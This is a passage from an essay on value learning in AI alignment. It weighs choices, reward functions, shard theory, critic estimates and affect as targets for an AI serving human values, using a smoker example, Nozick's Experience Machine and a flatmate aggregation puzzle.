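On the reward-based view, there is a definite answer for her, but nobody can check it in advance because it depends on how much reward she would find in decades of life without sight or without hearing, including from activities she has not yet learned to enjoy. An as-if theorist could wait to see what she chooses. McGregor and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their theorist already knows what the system would do in every situation, but no observer of a real person knows that much.

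### Which quantity an AI should serve

The question matters in practice for value learning, the proposal that AI systems should find out what people value and help them get it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that an approach based on preferences, sometimes called "reward" or "utility", dominates both the theory and practice of alignment. Butlin points out that people value things in several ways: through their choices, their desires and beliefs, the values their brains compute, and their reward functions. An AI that served the smoker's choices would supply him with cigarettes, while one that served his wish to stop would help him avoid them.

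Untried choices also matter more as a system becomes more capable. De Font-Reaulx notes that an AI that only picks songs needs to know what people think of songs, but a more powerful one would have to predict their views on unprecedented catastrophes. These situations can't all be listed in advance because, as Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, nobody can enumerate every possible use of a general-purpose model.

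Butlin asks whether human reward functions would make a good target. His test is to imagine a life that scores highly on a given set of a person's values. If that life would not be good for the person, the set is a bad target. To judge what is good for someone, he uses a list of goods that philosophers have defended, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He also uses Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they like while cutting them off from the real world. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good, so a target that gives it a high score is suspect.

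Reward functions match the list fairly well. A life high in reward would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. If high social reward requires real friendships, such a life would include those too. Knowledge and achievement seem to be missing, but if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some psychologists think, the life would also include knowledge and the development of abilities.

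The Experience Machine is a bigger problem. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from outside. An animal has to infer how rewarding a situation is from what it senses and then produce the reward signal in its own brain, so stimulating the brain directly could produce a life high in reward. Pleasure raises a similar problem. If pleasure is itself reward, a pleasant simulation is as rewarding as a pleasant life, but this does not follow if pleasure only signals reward. Butlin also warns that the brain's learning systems may use different reward functions, or that people may have no reward function at all.

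*Reward Function Design* gives some support to the more optimistic view. It proposes that the innate drives behind social life, morality and self-image produce reward that depends partly on what is happening in a person's mind. Someone could then feel bad about a betrayal that nobody will ever discover. This would bring moral concerns into the reward function but make it harder to infer, since two people could act alike and receive different rewards. It would not solve the Experience Machine problem, because a person can be mistaken about whether a friend is real.

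In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, values are influences on decisions that reward has formed and that particular contexts activate, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, the thoughts that led to the smile become stronger. This forms a "friendship-shard", which makes the person more likely to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

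Such a shard influences the person to see a friend, so an AI that served it would have no reason to stimulate their reward centre instead. Shard theory therefore does better than the reward-based view on the Experience Machine. But the smoker's urge at coffee breaks also seems to be an influence formed by reward and activated by context, so it would count as one of his values. Pope and Turner use the same process to explain human biases. If biases and values form in the same way, an AI cannot tell from their origin which of them to serve.

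A related proposal compares human preferences to the estimates of a critic in actor-critic learning. The critic predicts future reward, so it can give a low value to something that feels good at first. A person may reject heroin because she imagines the consequences of taking it, even though her reward system would respond strongly to it. The critic's estimates are therefore a more plausible account of what she wants than immediate reward is.

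However, a critic estimates value as if a person will go on behaving as they usually do. Suppose that stopping for good has a value of 10 to the smoker, while trying and failing has a value of −1. If he succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts, an accurate critic would give another attempt an expected value of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, which favours not trying. If an AI could help him succeed half the time, the expected value would be 4.5. The critic's present estimate is therefore a poor guide for an AI that could change what he is able to do.

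Sennesh and Ramstead would look for value in affect, the feeling that things are going well or badly, instead of inferring it from behaviour alone. They also doubt that asking people would work, because people's reports are a poor measure of their preferences. In their account, feelings reflect the state of the body and guide an animal towards what it needs, much as a worm moves towards food.

In the roundworm, some sensory neurons seem to respond to proportional changes. Their signal is approximately

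signal = rate of change of log(concentration)

where the concentration is that of a substance that attracts the worm. The signal is positive when the worm is moving towards more of the substance. A rise from 1 to 2 units adds up to the same total signal as a rise from 10 to 20, about 0.69 in both cases. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that good and bad feelings began as signals of this kind about the body's internal state, with weights that change as the body's needs do.

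If human comfort worked this way, the timing of the measurement would matter. Suppose a smoker's comfort falls by half between cigarettes and each cigarette restores it. The fall contributes −0.69 and the cigarette 0.69, so the cycle adds nothing. An AI that measured his feelings only while he smoked would conclude that cigarettes made his life better. It would have to measure them all day to see that each cigarette mainly relieved discomfort that followed the previous one.

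An AI would have to model a person's beliefs as well as their bodily state. Sennesh and Ramstead note that someone may experience a racing heart as attraction or as the strain of exercise, depending on what they believe is causing it. They acknowledge that a model of human affect would have to go far beyond the worm and include learning over time and reasoning about other minds.

### Why a good fit is not a reason to help

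A thermostat behaves as if it wanted a room to be at 20 degrees. McGregor and colleagues think this is a useful way to study it, but we have no duty to keep the room warm for the thermostat's sake. Some goal fits the behaviour of any system, so a good fit alone does not give us a reason to promote that goal. Requiring better predictions would not fix this, because a thermostat is more predictable than a person.

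The argument for going by choices is stronger for people, who usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does and have a claim to run them as they see fit. This is a good reason not to take away the smoker's cigarettes, but a much weaker reason to promote the quantity an observer inferred from his smoking, for example by having more cigarettes delivered before he runs out. His right to choose protects the choices he makes, and he may choose to quit tomorrow.

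People can also choose on the basis of false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it does almost no harm, and asks whether an AI should help the smoker do so or go by what the smoker would want if he knew the facts. An observer who knows about the false belief can predict both what the smoker will do now and what he would do if he knew the facts. But the observer cannot determine from the accuracy of these predictions whether the AI should serve the smoker's current preference or his informed one.

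The difficulty grows when an AI has to serve several people, as in Butlin's example of a system that promotes an aggregate of what many people value. Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both infers from their choices that a warm flat is worth 1 more than a cool one to Anna, and that a cool flat is worth 2 more than a warm one to Ben. The total value is then higher for a cool flat. But if Ben's choices are more consistent, with a temperature of 0.25, the same behaviour implies a difference of only 0.5 for him, and the total is higher for a warm flat. Even an observer who knew both temperatures could not tell from the choices alone whether one unit means the same to Anna as it does to Ben.

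To get from a fitted reward to a reason for acting, we therefore need a further premise about what matters. Butlin's test uses the premise that the values an AI promotes should make a person's life good for that person. Others are that we should give people what they would want if they were well informed, or what they endorse on reflection. In its summary of a paper on value alignment, Google DeepMind (2020) similarly says that technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose.

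Brain evidence can help us apply such a premise, but it cannot establish the premise. Suppose we have already decided that the man's wish to stop smoking should count for more than a habit he rejects when we choose how to help him. If recordings then showed that habit alone drives his smoking, we would know to help him stop.
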